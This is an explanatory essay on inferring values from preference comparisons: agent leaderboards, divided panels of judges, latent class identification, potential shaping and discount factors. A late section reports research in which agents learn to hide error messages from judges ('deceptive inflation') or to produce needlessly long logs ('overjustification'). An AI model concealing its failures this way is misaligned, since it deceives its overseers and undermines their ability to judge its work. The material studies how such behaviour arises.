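At the June launch, Arena varied only the orchestrator, the main language model that decides which tools to call. K was therefore 1, and the formula reduced to each model's average outcome minus the average across models. The scores ranged from +10.7% for GPT 5.5 (High) to −25.1% for Grok 4.3. They apply to agents built with Arena's own tools and surrounding software, and don't show how much those components contribute. Arena said rankings of other components were coming soon.

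Arena still ranks only orchestrators after its November methodology update, according to its help page (2026), last updated on 18 November. It assigns each new session a random model and gives the four signals equal weight in the overall score. If a response is likely to fail, the system may switch to another model partway through, and the outcome then depends on more than the assigned model.

Scores are relative to the average model, so they also change when new models join. If three models succeed 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, the best one scores +10. Adding a model that succeeds 80% of the time lowers its score to +5, but the gaps between the original models stay the same. Arena has also moved from percentages to an index scale in at least some rankings. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), dated 22 November, covers 69 models and 1,064,228 sessions and ranks Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) first with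 1,487.

Arena has studied the surrounding software separately. In September 2026, it reported tests of 21 combinations of models with three coding programs: Claude Code, Codex CLI and Pi. The choice of program could change the cost significantly even when success rates were similar, so a ranking based only on success could miss much of what the program contributes.

Pairwise votes have returned for one component, the image model. According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), users in some agent sessions have been able to choose between two generated images since 21 October, and Arena counts these votes in its separate image leaderboard. The votes compare the images directly, so Arena doesn't have to infer their value from the outcome of the session, but they don't measure how much a better image improves the website or document that the agent delivers.

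## Judges who want different things

Those image votes come from many users, who may want different things from an image, and any panel of judges can be divided in the same way. In an invented example, half of the judges of illustrated articles care only about the text and half care only about the picture. To each judge, a good version of the part they care about is worth 4 more than a bad version.

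The developers ask the panel to compare an article with good text and a bad picture against one with bad text and a good picture. Text judges choose the first article 98.2% of the time and picture judges 1.8% of the time, so the pooled vote is 50:50. A panel of judges who were indifferent between the two articles would produce the same result. The developers could please the divided panel by giving each judge the kind of article they prefer, but the indifferent panel would gain nothing from this.

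Economists often handle such differences with a latent class choice model. In *Semi-nonparametric Latent Class Choice Model with a Flexible Class Membership Component*, Sfeir, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020) use one to study how people choose between ways of travelling. The main alternative, mixed logit, usually lets tastes vary continuously. Classes are easier to interpret, but using only a few may oversimplify how people differ.

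### What pooled votes can reveal

Other comparisons give the developers some evidence that the panel is divided.

| Comparison | Text judges | Picture judges | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good text alone preferred to neither | 98.2% | 50.0% | 74.1% |
| Good picture alone preferred to neither | 50.0% | 98.2% | 74.1% |
| Both good preferred to neither | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| Good text alone preferred to good picture alone | 98.2% | 1.8% | 50.0% |

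A single Bradley-Terry judge with the pooled win rate of 74.1% would value each improvement at 1.05. If values add, this judge would prefer the article with both improvements 89.1% of the time, not 98.2%. Developers who assumed that all judges were alike would therefore infer a positive interaction of about 1.9 between text and picture, although no judge in the panel has one. (Gentzkow's correlated tastes cause a similar confusion in bundle choice.)

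The interaction would not explain all the votes either. It implies that a good picture adds 2.95 to the value of an article that already has good text, so between the two articles with good text, the one with the good picture should win 95.0% of the time. In the panel it wins only 74.1%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, then, no single set of values for the four articles fits the votes, and the developers can conclude that the judges differ.

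This conclusion depends heavily on the logistic formula. A panel of identical judges would produce the same pooled win rates as the divided panel if they valued each improvement at 1 and the win rate rose linearly, by 24.1 percentage points per unit of value. They would prefer either improvement alone 74.1% of the time and both together 98.2% of the time, and they would split 50:50 between good text and a good picture.

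If the logistic formula does hold and there are exactly two classes, pooled comparisons can "generically" identify both, meaning that values drawn at random have zero probability of being an exception. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove this in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*. But the judges have to compare enough different items. Four articles give only six win rates, while two classes have seven unknowns: three differences in value for each class, and the share of judges in one of them. In the example, a panel with 49% text judges, who value good text at about 4.8, and 51% picture judges, who value a good picture at about 3.6, produces the same six win rates as the original panel.

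### Asking twice and allowing abstentions

Asking each judge the same question twice distinguishes the divided panel from the indifferent one without relying on the logistic formula. When choosing between good text and a good picture, a judge in the divided panel gives the same answer both times with probability 0.982² + 0.018², or 0.965. An indifferent judge does so with probability 0.5. With 20 judges, about 19 would repeat their answer in the divided panel and about 10 in the indifferent one.

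Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly what such data identify, without assuming Bradley-Terry or any other model of values. For each comparison of A with B, they define three quantities:

- μ is the average preference, the probability that a judge prefers A minus the probability that a judge prefers B.
- τ is persistent disagreement, the variance across judges of each judge's own average preference.
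- α is the probability that a judge has no strict preference, for example because the two seem tied or impossible to compare.

When the developers force a choice, judges with no strict preference are assumed to flip a fair coin. Anonymous votes then favour A with probability (1 + μ)/2, so they identify μ. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the votes are compatible with every non-negative α and τ that satisfy

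α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

and with no others. If A wins 70% of the votes, μ is 0.4 and α can be anything from 0 to 0.6. Persistent disagreement can be as high as 0.84 if α is 0, but only 0.24 if α is 0.6.

At 50:50 the votes allow three extreme explanations, which predict different results once the developers collect other data.

| Explanation | A wins | Same judge repeats the answer | Judge abstains if allowed |
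|---|---|---|---|
| Every judge's preference changes at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A and half always prefer B | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Every judge finds A and B tied | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Repeated votes identify τ, the covariance between a judge's two answers when A is coded as +1 and B as −1. Equivalently, τ is twice the difference between the rate at which two different judges disagree and the rate at which a judge disagrees with their own earlier answer. In the divided panel these rates are 50% and 3.5%, so τ is 0.93. Abstentions identify α directly. Neither kind of data can replace the other, because repeated votes can't distinguish ties from random changes of mind, and abstentions don't show whether judges are changing their minds at random or are lastingly split.

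These results assume that a judge's two answers are related only through the judge's lasting tastes. A judge who remembers the first answer and repeats it for consistency will look more committed than they are, so the developers might wait before asking again. The results also assume that undecided judges choose as if by a fair coin. If they tend to choose whichever article they see first, forced votes no longer identify even μ. τ covers every stable difference between judges, including different readings of the instructions, so a high τ does not prove that they have different values.

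### Three votes from each judge

Repeating one comparison shows that judges disagree about it, but the developers also want to know how large each class of judges is and what its members value. To find out, they can link each judge's answers to several questions. They need a record of which answers came from the same person, but not the judges' names.

Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, show when such records are enough, building on a theorem of Joseph Kruskal's about three-way tables. Their model has r classes, and within a class a judge's answers to different questions are independent. For each question, write a table with one row for each class, listing the probabilities of the possible answers. The table's Kruskal rank is the largest number I such that every set of I rows is linearly independent.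 If every class has some members and the ranks for three questions satisfy

I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2

then the answers identify the share of judges in each class and all of the answer probabilities, except for the labels of the classes.

With two classes, the ranks must add up to 6. Each table has two rows, so this happens only if the classes answer each of the three questions with different probabilities. The developers could ask about better text alone, a better picture alone, and good text against a good picture. Asking about both improvements together wouldn't help, because both classes prefer the improved article 98.2% of the time.

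Two answers from each judge are not enough to determine how preferences vary across a panel. Suppose that half of one panel chooses good text over a good picture 80% of the time and the other half does so 20% of the time. In a second panel, 30% of judges choose good text 95.8% of the time and the remaining 70% do so 30.4% of the time. If each judge votes twice, good text gets half of all votes in both panels, and 34% of judges in each panel choose it both times. The panels differ only when each judge votes a third time, with 26.0% of the first panel and 28.4% of the second choosing good text all three times. It would take about 1,400 judges for this gap to reach two standard errors.

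Larger numbers of classes need more questions or more possible answers. Allman and colleagues show that if question j has κⱼ possible answers, three questions generically identify r classes whenever

min(r, κ₁) + min(r, κ₂) + min(r, κ₃) ≥ 2r + 2

With three classes and two possible answers, the left side is 6 and the right side is 8, so the condition fails. Adding "no preference" as a third answer raises the left side to 9, so the condition holds. If the developers keep to two answers, 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 questions are always enough for r classes: five questions for three or four classes, and seven for five to eight.

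Checking that the observed frequencies outnumber the unknowns is not a safe substitute for these conditions. Allman and colleagues cite an example from Leo Goodman in which respondents from three classes answer four yes-or-no questions. There are 14 unknowns and 15 independent frequencies, yet infinitely many sets of values fit the same data.

Which class is called class 1 and which class 2 is still arbitrary, but this doesn't matter here. Under either labeling, the data identify a class containing half of the judges, who nearly always choose better text and are indifferent to pictures.

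The theorem also assumes that the number of classes is known and that nothing besides class links a judge's answers. The second assumption fails if, for example, a judge who dislikes one particular picture marks down every article that contains it. An analyst could then mistake judges with this dislike for a separate class. If the assumptions hold, the developers can apply the Bradley-Terry formula within each class and find that better text is worth 4 to one class and 0 to the other. This still doesn't give them values for intermediate outputs that judges don't see, such as a retriever's documents.

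### Choosing among three options

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) show in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that when developers can get only one answer from each judge, asking judges to choose among three outputs instead of two can make a large difference. They assume that an output's value to a judge is a weighted sum of known features, such as relevance and style, and try to recover how the weights vary across judges.

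With two options this is impossible in general. If half the judges have weights β and half have −β, every comparison comes out 50:50, however large β is. More generally, judges with exactly opposite weights cancel out in every comparison, so replacing them with indifferent judges would not change any win rate. This doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues, who assume exactly two classes and allow for rare exceptions. Chidambaram and colleagues allow any distribution of weights, so the votes have many more possible explanations.

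Asking judges to choose among three reports can distinguish divided judges from indifferent ones. Suppose half the judges like long reports and half like short ones, and each step from short to medium to long raises a report's value by 4 for the first group and lowers it by 4 for the second. Every pair of reports splits the votes 50:50, as it would if all the judges were indifferent. But when judges pick their favourite of the three, using the logit formula that extends Bradley-Terry to several options, the medium report gets only 1.8% of the votes, compared with a third from indifferent judges.

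In econometrics, Fox, Kim and colleagues (2011) proved that choices among several products identify the whole distribution of weights in the logit model, even if the products' characteristics vary only locally. Chidambaram and colleagues restate the conditions for language models. There must be at least three options, and their features must vary in every direction around zero. Judges' weights must be independent of the options they see, which would not hold if an AI router showed technical reports mainly to experts. Very large weights must also be rare enough for the distribution's moments to determine it.

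Telling apart judges who want different things requires a variety of options. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) studies judges who rank a fixed set of items from best to worst, as if they repeatedly chose the best remaining item by the logit formula. Even complete rankings do not always identify two classes of judges when there are only three items, but they do when there are four or more.

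Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on three simulated personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each simulated user gave a single answer, and an algorithm tried to sort the users into groups and train a language model for each group. Three-way choices raised the models' accuracy for the two opposites from 51.5% to 58.4% and from 55.0% to 58.4%, but accuracy for the third personality fell slightly, from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models trained with the true groups known reached 71% to 77%, so even where identification is possible in principle, the algorithm fell well short of it in practice.

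Many two-way comparisons from one judge can also identify that judge's weights. But this takes at least as many sufficiently different comparisons as there are features, and a language model may have a very large number of features.

### Average values

A developer who can build only one version of a system may need only the average value across judges, not each judge's value. Pooled votes don't identify the average either. In the original panel, better text is worth 2 on average (4 to half of the judges and 0 to the rest), but a single Bradley-Terry fit to the votes on better text gives 1.05. *The Sign Estimator* describes the same general problem, in which standard training gives strong preferences too little influence and weak ones too much.

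A different formula wouldn't solve this, because two panels with different average values can produce identical pooled win rates. In the panel with 49% text judges and 51% picture judges, better text is worth about 2.4 on average and a better picture about 1.8, while in the original panel both are worth 2. The developers therefore can't tell from the win rates whether improving the language model or the image generator would add more value. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that with at least two types of judge, anonymous votes cannot identify even the ranking of outputs by average value.

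They also show that direct preference optimization, a common method that trains a language model on votes without a separate reward model, instead ranks each output by how often it beats a randomly drawn alternative. This can favour outputs that nobody likes much. In one of their examples, a third of judges value long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. Another third value short summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and long ones at 0. The rest value medium summaries at 1 and the others at 0. Medium summaries have the lowest average value, 1 compared with 1.33 for each of the others, but they win 50.3% of comparisons with either.

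The ranking also depends on which alternatives the judges see. Shirali and colleagues used Pew survey data on 1,519 questions to estimate how much different groups value each answer. Changing how often the answers appeared in comparisons could change the pooled ranking for 306 questions, or 20%, and the top answer for 136.

Linking pairs of votes by the same judge allows a partial correction. Shirali and colleagues use the linked votes to estimate how much choice probabilities vary between judges, and from that they estimate the variance of the underlying values. The estimate is approximate and works best when disagreement is mild. When the divided panel chooses between good text and a good picture, the difference in value is 4 for half of the judges and −4 for the rest, so the true variance is 16, but the formula gives only about 3.7.

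Developers can calculate the judges' average value exactly if they know each judge's type and can get a vote from every type on every comparison. Suppose one text judge and one picture judge each compare better text with worse text. Both prefer the better text 49.1% of the time, and both prefer the worse text 0.9% of the time. The ratio of these percentages is 54.6, and its natural logarithm is 4. Dividing by the number of judges gives the correct average of 2. This method uses only unanimous votes, so it discards many votes when judges disagree strongly. If the judges compared good text with a good picture, it would discard 96% of the pairs of votes.

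Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, this waste is unavoidable for any method that trains a model directly on the votes and converges on the best average. In a test with three simulated types, the unanimous-vote method raised agreement with the true average ranking from 67.4% to 71.7% for a directly trained language model, and from 89.6% to 93.9% for a reward model. The alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type and average their scores, which uses all the votes but takes more computation.

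### Judges with unknown noise

Because these values are in units of each judge's noise, the averages give more weight to judges who answer consistently. If all judges have the same underlying values, their votes identify how noisy they are relative to one another, because a judge whose log-odds are always twice another's must have half the noise. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) gives each judge a separate scale for this reason, and in one version lets the scale vary with the length of the question. The text and picture judges don't share values, so this method would not suit them. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (2026) instead estimates each judge's own scores, which that judge's comparisons can identify up to a constant, and separates the panel's consensus from the disagreements.

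AI judges may also favour or penalize outputs from their own family of models. *OSCAR* (2026) gives an example with two candidates from different families and one judge from each family. If both judges split their votes 50:50, the candidates may be equally good and the judges unbiased. But the first candidate could also be better by 1, while its own family's judge is biased against it by 1 and the other judge is biased towards the second candidate by 1. A judge from a third family would separate the two cases, because it would choose the first candidate 50% of the time if the candidates were equally good and 73.1% of the time if the first were better by 1.

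Noise can also vary between outputs. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, assume that the value a judge sees in output i is normally distributed with mean rᵢ and standard deviation sᵢ. The probability of preferring output 1 to output 2 is then

Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. As in the Bradley-Terry model, the level and the unit of value are arbitrary. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation, for example, changes none of these probabilities, so comparisons alone can't determine both the values and the noise levels.

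Two anchor questions about each output solve the problem. An anchor question asks whether a single output is above a fixed standard, such as "acceptable" or "excellent". If the standards have values t₁ and t₂, and z₁ and z₂ are the normal scores (the inverse of Φ) of the shares of judges who answer yes, then

s = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = t₁ + s·z₁

For example, suppose "acceptable" is set at 0 and "excellent" at 2. If 84.1% of judges call an article acceptable and 15.9% call it excellent, the normal scores are 1 and −1, so the article has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If the figures for another article are 69.1% and 30.9%, its mean is also 1 but its standard deviation is 2. A direct comparison of the two articles would split 50:50 and would not show this difference.

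The anchors work only if "acceptable" and "excellent" mean the same thing for every output. In simulations, Fang and colleagues recovered the means and the variances. In tests on four sets of real preference data, their method outperformed the alternatives, but the anchor answers came from the scores of other reward models or AI judges, so those tests don't show how consistently people would apply the two standards.

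The estimated standard deviation also combines each judge's own noise with disagreement between judges. An article with good text and a bad picture might get mixed answers because every judge is unsure, or because text judges call it excellent and picture judges call it unacceptable. The developers could separate these cases by asking each judge the anchor questions twice.

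## Comparing whole sequences of steps

Even judges who share the same values and answer consistently may not reveal what each component should do when components work one after another. Suppose that one language model drafts a report and a second one edits it. Each step earns a reward, and the value of the finished report is the sum of the two rewards. In this invented example, the drafting model can write draft a or draft b:

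| | Reward for drafting | Reward for editing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Draft b | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Judges who compare the complete sequences prefer the one with draft a 73.1% of the time.

If we move 5 points from draft a's first step to its second, drafting earns −3 and editing earns 6. The total is still 3, so no comparison of complete sequences changes. But a drafting model that maximizes the reward for its own step will now write draft b, which earns 0 for that step instead of −3. The continuation values of the two drafts are still 3 and 2, so a model that maximizes continuation value still writes draft a.

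### Potential shaping

Moving reward between steps in this way is called potential shaping. A state is everything that matters for the later steps, such as the user's request and the draft so far. Potential shaping gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward for going from s to s′ by action a to

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ is the weight of a reward one step later relative to a reward now. The example has no discounting, so γ is 1. The potential is −5 once draft a exists and 0 in every other state, so writing draft a loses 5 and editing it gains 5.

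Over a sequence of n steps, the potential of every intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, so the total changes only by

γⁿΦ(s_n) − Φ(s₀)

The potential is zero once a task is finished, so shaping adds the same constant, −Φ(s₀), to the total reward of every sequence that starts in s₀. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policies are best.

Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited noisy comparisons of complete sequences identify the reward for every step that can occur, up to potential shaping, if the noise is logistic and the discount factor is known. The potential must have the same value in every starting state. If judges only compare reports on the same request, this starting value can differ between requests, just as the Bradley-Terry model leaves a free constant for each question.

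If the drafting model can write 1,000 different drafts, the judgments leave 1,000 numbers undetermined, one for each draft. But they determine the total values of complete sequences up to a single shared constant, so they identify the best way to run the whole system.

Developers could identify separate values for text and pictures from judgments of illustrated articles by assuming that good text is worth the same beside every picture. They could similarly rule out potential shaping, which makes the reward for editing depend on the draft, by assuming that a given edit is worth the same in every draft. But that assumption is hard to defend when an editor's job is to fix the mistakes in a particular draft.

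### Comparing fragments

Developers could also ask judges to compare fragments of sequences. Skalse and colleagues show that these comparisons identify the reward for every step that can occur, if judges compare fragments of every length and score each one by the rewards in it. In the example, judges who compare only the drafting steps prefer draft a 88.1% of the time under the original rewards and 4.7% of the time after the shift. Comparing a single step with an empty fragment, in which nothing happens, also determines the level of the rewards.

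If all the fragments are equally long, the level remains unknown. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe an agent that loses 1 point for each step it takes to reach a goal. Adding 2 points to every step raises the total of every two-step fragment by 4, so no comparison between them changes. But the agent now gains a point for each step and does best by never reaching the goal. This matters for AI agents that decide when to stop searching or revising.

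Noiseless judges reveal only the order of the totals, which is not enough to determine which action is better when an action has uncertain results. In another example from Knox and colleagues, a safe action always earns 0 and a risky one earns 11 or −10 with equal probability. The risky action is better by 0.5 on average, but if the win were worth 9 instead of 11, the safe action would be better by 0.5. A noiseless judge ranks the three outcomes the same way in both cases.

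Logistic noise in the judge's choices would make the difference detectable in principle, but only with many comparisons. The judge would choose the safe outcome over the win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the win is worth 11, and once in 8,100 if it is worth 9. Asking judges to choose between the safe action and the gamble itself is much more direct. Skalse and colleagues show that choices between such gambles identify the total values, up to an additive constant and the choice of unit, even without noise.

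### When the surrounding system changes

Developers often want to reuse a learned reward after changing another component. Skalse and colleagues prove that this reuse can fail completely when the data reflect only the average consequences of an action, as continuation values do.

In the earlier retriever example, the writer was equally likely to turn the technical papers into an excellent report worth 3 or a muddled one worth 1. A reward function that swapped these two values would give the same continuation value, 2. With the weaker writer, which muddled nine reports in ten, the true continuation value was 1.2, but the swapped rewards would give 2.8.

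The theorem is that if a change affects what an action leads to, reward functions that fit the old data perfectly can imply any expected reward for that action in the new system. It also applies to data on behaviour if the behaviour depends only on continuation values. It assumes that a step's reward can depend on the step's result, as it does here.

Comparing complete sequences avoids this problem if judges can see what happened, because they would directly rate the excellent report above the muddled one. When a new writer changes only how often familiar results occur, the totals learned from the old system still apply, but those totals provide no guidance about results the old system could never produce.

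Data from several systems can help. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) cite earlier work showing that combining behaviour from multiple environments reduces the ambiguity. For the retriever, two writers are enough. If x is the value of an excellent report and y the value of a muddled one, measured on the same scale for both writers, then

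0.5x + 0.5y = 2 and 0.1x + 0.9y = 1.2

and the only solution is x = 3 and y = 1.

### Inferring rewards from observed choices

Sometimes developers have records of decisions instead of judgments. Suppose an experienced human editor looks at both drafts and picks one to work on. The choice depends on how good each draft is now and how good the editor expects the finished report to be. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that learning from judges' comparisons does not involve explaining anyone's behaviour in this way.

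Economists study such decisions with dynamic discrete choice models, for example when people decide whether to retire or stay in education. In each state x, the decision maker values option a at

v_a(x) = u_a(x) + βE[V(x′) | a, x]

plus a random taste shock, and picks the option with the highest value. Here u is the utility of the current step, V(x′) is the value of being in the next state and β is the discount factor. The data show how often people choose each option in each state and which states follow.

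John Rust showed in 1994 that such data do not generally identify the utilities. Magnac and Thesmar (2002) showed in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* that an investigator must also fix the discount factor, the distribution of the taste shocks, and the current and future utility of one reference option. Exactly one set of utilities for the other options then fits the data. Fixing a different discount factor, for example, would give different utilities that fit equally well.

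Suppose the editor picks draft a over draft b 73.1% of the time and the taste shocks produce logistic choice probabilities. Draft a's value to the editor must then be 1 higher than draft b's. Suppose also that the editing steps that follow are known to be worth 1 for draft a and 2 for draft b. An editor who counts future rewards fully must get 2 more from draft a at the start, while an editor who ignores the future must get only 1 more. Both editors would pick draft a equally often. Magnac and Thesmar cite Charles Manski's general result that a model in which people ignore the future can always fit as well as one in which they look ahead.

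Even if the discount factor and the shocks are known, choice probabilities leave many utilities undetermined. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) count how many in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*. With 3 actions and 100 states, there are 300 utilities but only 200 independent choice probabilities, which leaves one free number for each state. This is again potential shaping, which changes the value of every option in a state by the same amount and so never affects which option someone picks there.

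Researchers often remove this freedom by setting the utility of one action to zero in every state. This is harmless in a one-step choice, where only differences between options matter. But in a sequence, it also restricts how utility can vary between states.

### Exclusion restrictions for the discount factor

Developers can choose the discount factor for an AI agent, but they have to infer a human editor's. A common way to infer it is to look for something that affects future rewards but not current ones.

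*Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) discusses an example from Medicare, the US health insurance programme. Patients paid 25% of their drug costs until their yearly spending reached $2,510, and then the full cost until it reached $5,726. A patient who ignored the future would cut back only after reaching $2,510, while one who looked ahead would start when close to it. The exclusion restriction is that a prescription's current utility is the same at different spending levels below $2,510.

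In the drafting example, the developers could improve the editing tools so that the reward for editing draft a rises from 1 to 2 while the draft itself stays the same. An editor who counts future rewards fully would then pick draft a 88.1% of the time instead of 73.1%. An editor with a discount factor of 0.5 would pick it 81.8% of the time, and one who ignores the future would stay at 73.1%. The size of the change therefore identifies the discount factor, if the developers know how much the tools raised the reward.

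In longer tasks, one such restriction may not be enough, because the value of the next state also depends on the discount factor. Abbring and Daljord construct a case with three states and two options in which discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 fit the same choices. This can happen because caring little about a large difference in future value can lead to the same choice as caring a lot about a small one. In general, a restriction narrows the discount factor to a set of separate values, with only finitely many outside a small range near 1. Some problems, including many in which the only decision is when to stop, allow only one value.

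A second restriction can rule out the wrong values. Modeling people who put extra weight on the present requires two discount factors, and *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that estimating both takes at least two restrictions.

### Predictions that survive the ambiguity

The ambiguity is harmless for some predictions about a changed system. The table compares predictions under the original rewards with predictions after 5 points are shifted from drafting to editing.

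| Change to the system | Values of drafts a and b, original rewards | Values of drafts a and b, shifted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 and 2 | 3 and 2 |
| Add 2 to the reward for writing draft b | 3 and 4 | 3 and 4 |
| Double all rewards for drafting | 5 and 2 | 0 and 2 |
| Stop before editing half the time | 2.5 and 1 | 0 and 1 |

The two versions give the same result for the fixed bonus, but they differ on which draft is better when the rewards for drafting double or when the system sometimes stops early.

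Kalouptsidi and colleagues give general conditions under which dynamic discrete choice models can validly predict behaviour after a policy change. The predictions remain valid when the policy adds a preset amount to utilities, or removes an option without also removing any states. They are generally invalid when the policy changes which states follow an action, and they are valid for proportional changes to utilities only in special cases. Assumptions about the form of the utilities can make some of these invalid predictions valid, but only if the assumptions are correct.

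Kalouptsidi and colleagues illustrate the difference with data on US farmland, where owners decide each year whether to plant crops. An earlier model had set some of the costs of switching between uses to zero in order to identify the rest. They added resale prices for land, which they treated as a measure of the value of owning a field in a particular state. The resale prices contradicted the assumption that those costs were zero. Both versions of the model predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns. But for a policy resembling a fertilizer tax, which makes replanting more expensive, the two versions predicted responses in opposite directions.

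The land prices helped because they measured continuation values directly. Developers of an AI system have no such prices but can estimate continuation values by rerunning the system from an intermediate output.

### Judges who look ahead

Comparisons of fragments identify the reward for each step only if judges score a fragment by the rewards in it. Knox and colleagues doubt that people do this. They imagine one fragment in which a car is speeding towards a wall but has not yet crashed, and another in which a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first car has lost no reward so far, but most people would probably prefer the second fragment.

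They propose that judges instead score a fragment by its regret, which measures how far its actions fall short of the best available ones. When actions have certain results, the regret of a fragment is

V*(start) − (sum of its rewards + V*(end))

where V* is the highest total reward still obtainable from a state. Knox and colleagues collected preferences from people on Amazon Mechanical Turk about routes in a simulated delivery task. Regret predicted their choices better than the sum of rewards, and training on it led to better routes.

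*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) argues instead that judges add the rewards so far to their own, possibly mistaken, estimate of future reward. Assuming the three kinds of judge know what the editing step will earn, they would answer as follows in the drafting example.

| Comparison | Rewards so far | Rewards so far plus expected future reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
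| Drafting a preferred to drafting b | 88.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| Editing a preferred to editing b | 26.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% |
| Complete sequence with a preferred to that with b | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

Developers who wrongly assume that judges look only at the rewards so far will conclude from the first row that drafting a is worth 1 more than drafting b, when the true difference is 2. But if they want the drafts' continuation values, judges who look ahead give them the right difference.

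The answers also help check how judges think. If judges count only the rewards so far, the log-odds for the two steps must add up to the log-odds for the complete sequences. They do in the first column (2 − 1 = 1) but not in the second (1 − 1 = 0). The check is only partial because regret also passes it (1 + 0 = 1).

If judges score by regret, their answers to every possible comparison of fragments identify the best policies, even when those answers are noiseless. But potential shaping leaves regret unchanged, so the answers can't determine how much reward belongs to each step. Scoring by regret also requires judges to know the best action. If a judge prefers a detour because they mistakenly believe it is a shortcut, a learner that knows the detour is longer may infer that the judge likes it for its own sake.

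Marklund and Van Roy's method can separate such beliefs from goals by estimating the rewards and the judge's expectations together. They tested it on two simulated judges who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5 × 5 grid. One judge wrongly believed that the robot could leave the grid on one side and reappear on the other. The method recovered the same rewards from both judges, but it took about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

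Choosing fragments that end in the same state speeds this up, because the judge's expectations about the future then cancel out. In the second row of the table, for example, both fragments end with a finished report. The method also works for judges who count only the rewards so far, but it can fail for judges who score by regret and hold mistaken beliefs.

Complete sequences avoid most of these difficulties. Regret and the sum of rewards predict the same choices between sequences that start in the same state, run to the end and involve no chance. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses complete sequences in its simulations for this reason. But a learner must then work out which steps produced a good or bad total, and the paper suggests that this made its results noisier.

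### Judges who see only part of the sequence

The results for complete sequences assume that judges know what happened at every step. But users of an AI agent may see its answer and not the websites it read or the commands it ran. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies judges who form a belief about the hidden steps and score each sequence by its expected value under that belief.

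In one example from Lang and colleagues, an agent installs software and can hide its error messages. When the log shows no errors, a trusting judge doesn't suspect a hidden failure, so training on the judge's choices teaches the agent to hide errors. They call this deceptive inflation. In another example, the judge is too suspicious of a silent log, so the agent learns to prove that it did the work by producing long logs that the judge would rather not read. They call this overjustification. They prove that if standard training favours a policy that only looks best over one that is best, the favoured policy must have at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the judge sees.

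Correcting for the judge's beliefs may not be enough. Suppose, in an invented example, that a judge reads a report and believes there is an 80% chance that the agent checked its sources. A checked report is worth 3 to the judge and an unchecked one −2, so the expected value is 2. Values of 1 for a checked report and 6 for an unchecked one would give the same expected value:

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2

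If the judge has the same 80% belief after every report, no number of comparisons can distinguish the two sets of values. But under the second set, the agent should never check its sources. This ambiguity is worse than potential shaping, which moves reward between steps but never changes which policy is best.

Lang and colleagues describe exactly what remains ambiguous when the developers know the judge's beliefs. Apart from adding a constant, a change to the sequences' values leaves every choice the same if it averages to zero under every belief that the judge's observations produce. The change must also be one that rewards for individual states could generate, and in the example with the long logs, this requirement removes the ambiguity completely. When no ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

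In four simulated cases, standard training never found the best policy, while a version that took the judge's beliefs into account found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck, because the data still allowed other policies. Developers could also show some judges the full record. In the invented example, asking a judge to compare a report they know was checked with one they know was not would show which they value more.

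A learner may also lack information it needs. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) considers AI systems that can't observe a user's goals or beliefs. A reward model that scores only the current message has to give the same answer the same score in two conversations, even if the earlier messages show that the answer helps one user and misleads the other.

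Because developers can't realistically know what probability a judge gives to every possible sequence, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a judge's belief as a list of features the judge thinks are present, each with some strength. The judge's score is the sum of the features' values, weighted by these strengths. For example, if a judge wrongly believes that a robot hand has grasped a ball, the developers can treat the judge's approval as evidence that grasping is good, not that the robot's actual movement is good.

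The judge's scores identify the value of every possible sequence if the judge's beliefs vary enough. Suppose accuracy is worth 2 and clarity is worth 1, but the judge assumes that every clear report is accurate and every unclear one is inaccurate. The judge's choices then show only that the two features together are worth 3. Adding a clear report with obvious errors would separate the two values, because the judge would see that it was clear but inaccurate.

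Developers may not know which features a judge uses either. Lang and Forré show that other features can work if they can represent every set of values and judgments that the judge's features allow, and if the beliefs expressed in them are varied enough. They suggest building such features from the internal representations of large AI models, but have not yet tested the idea.

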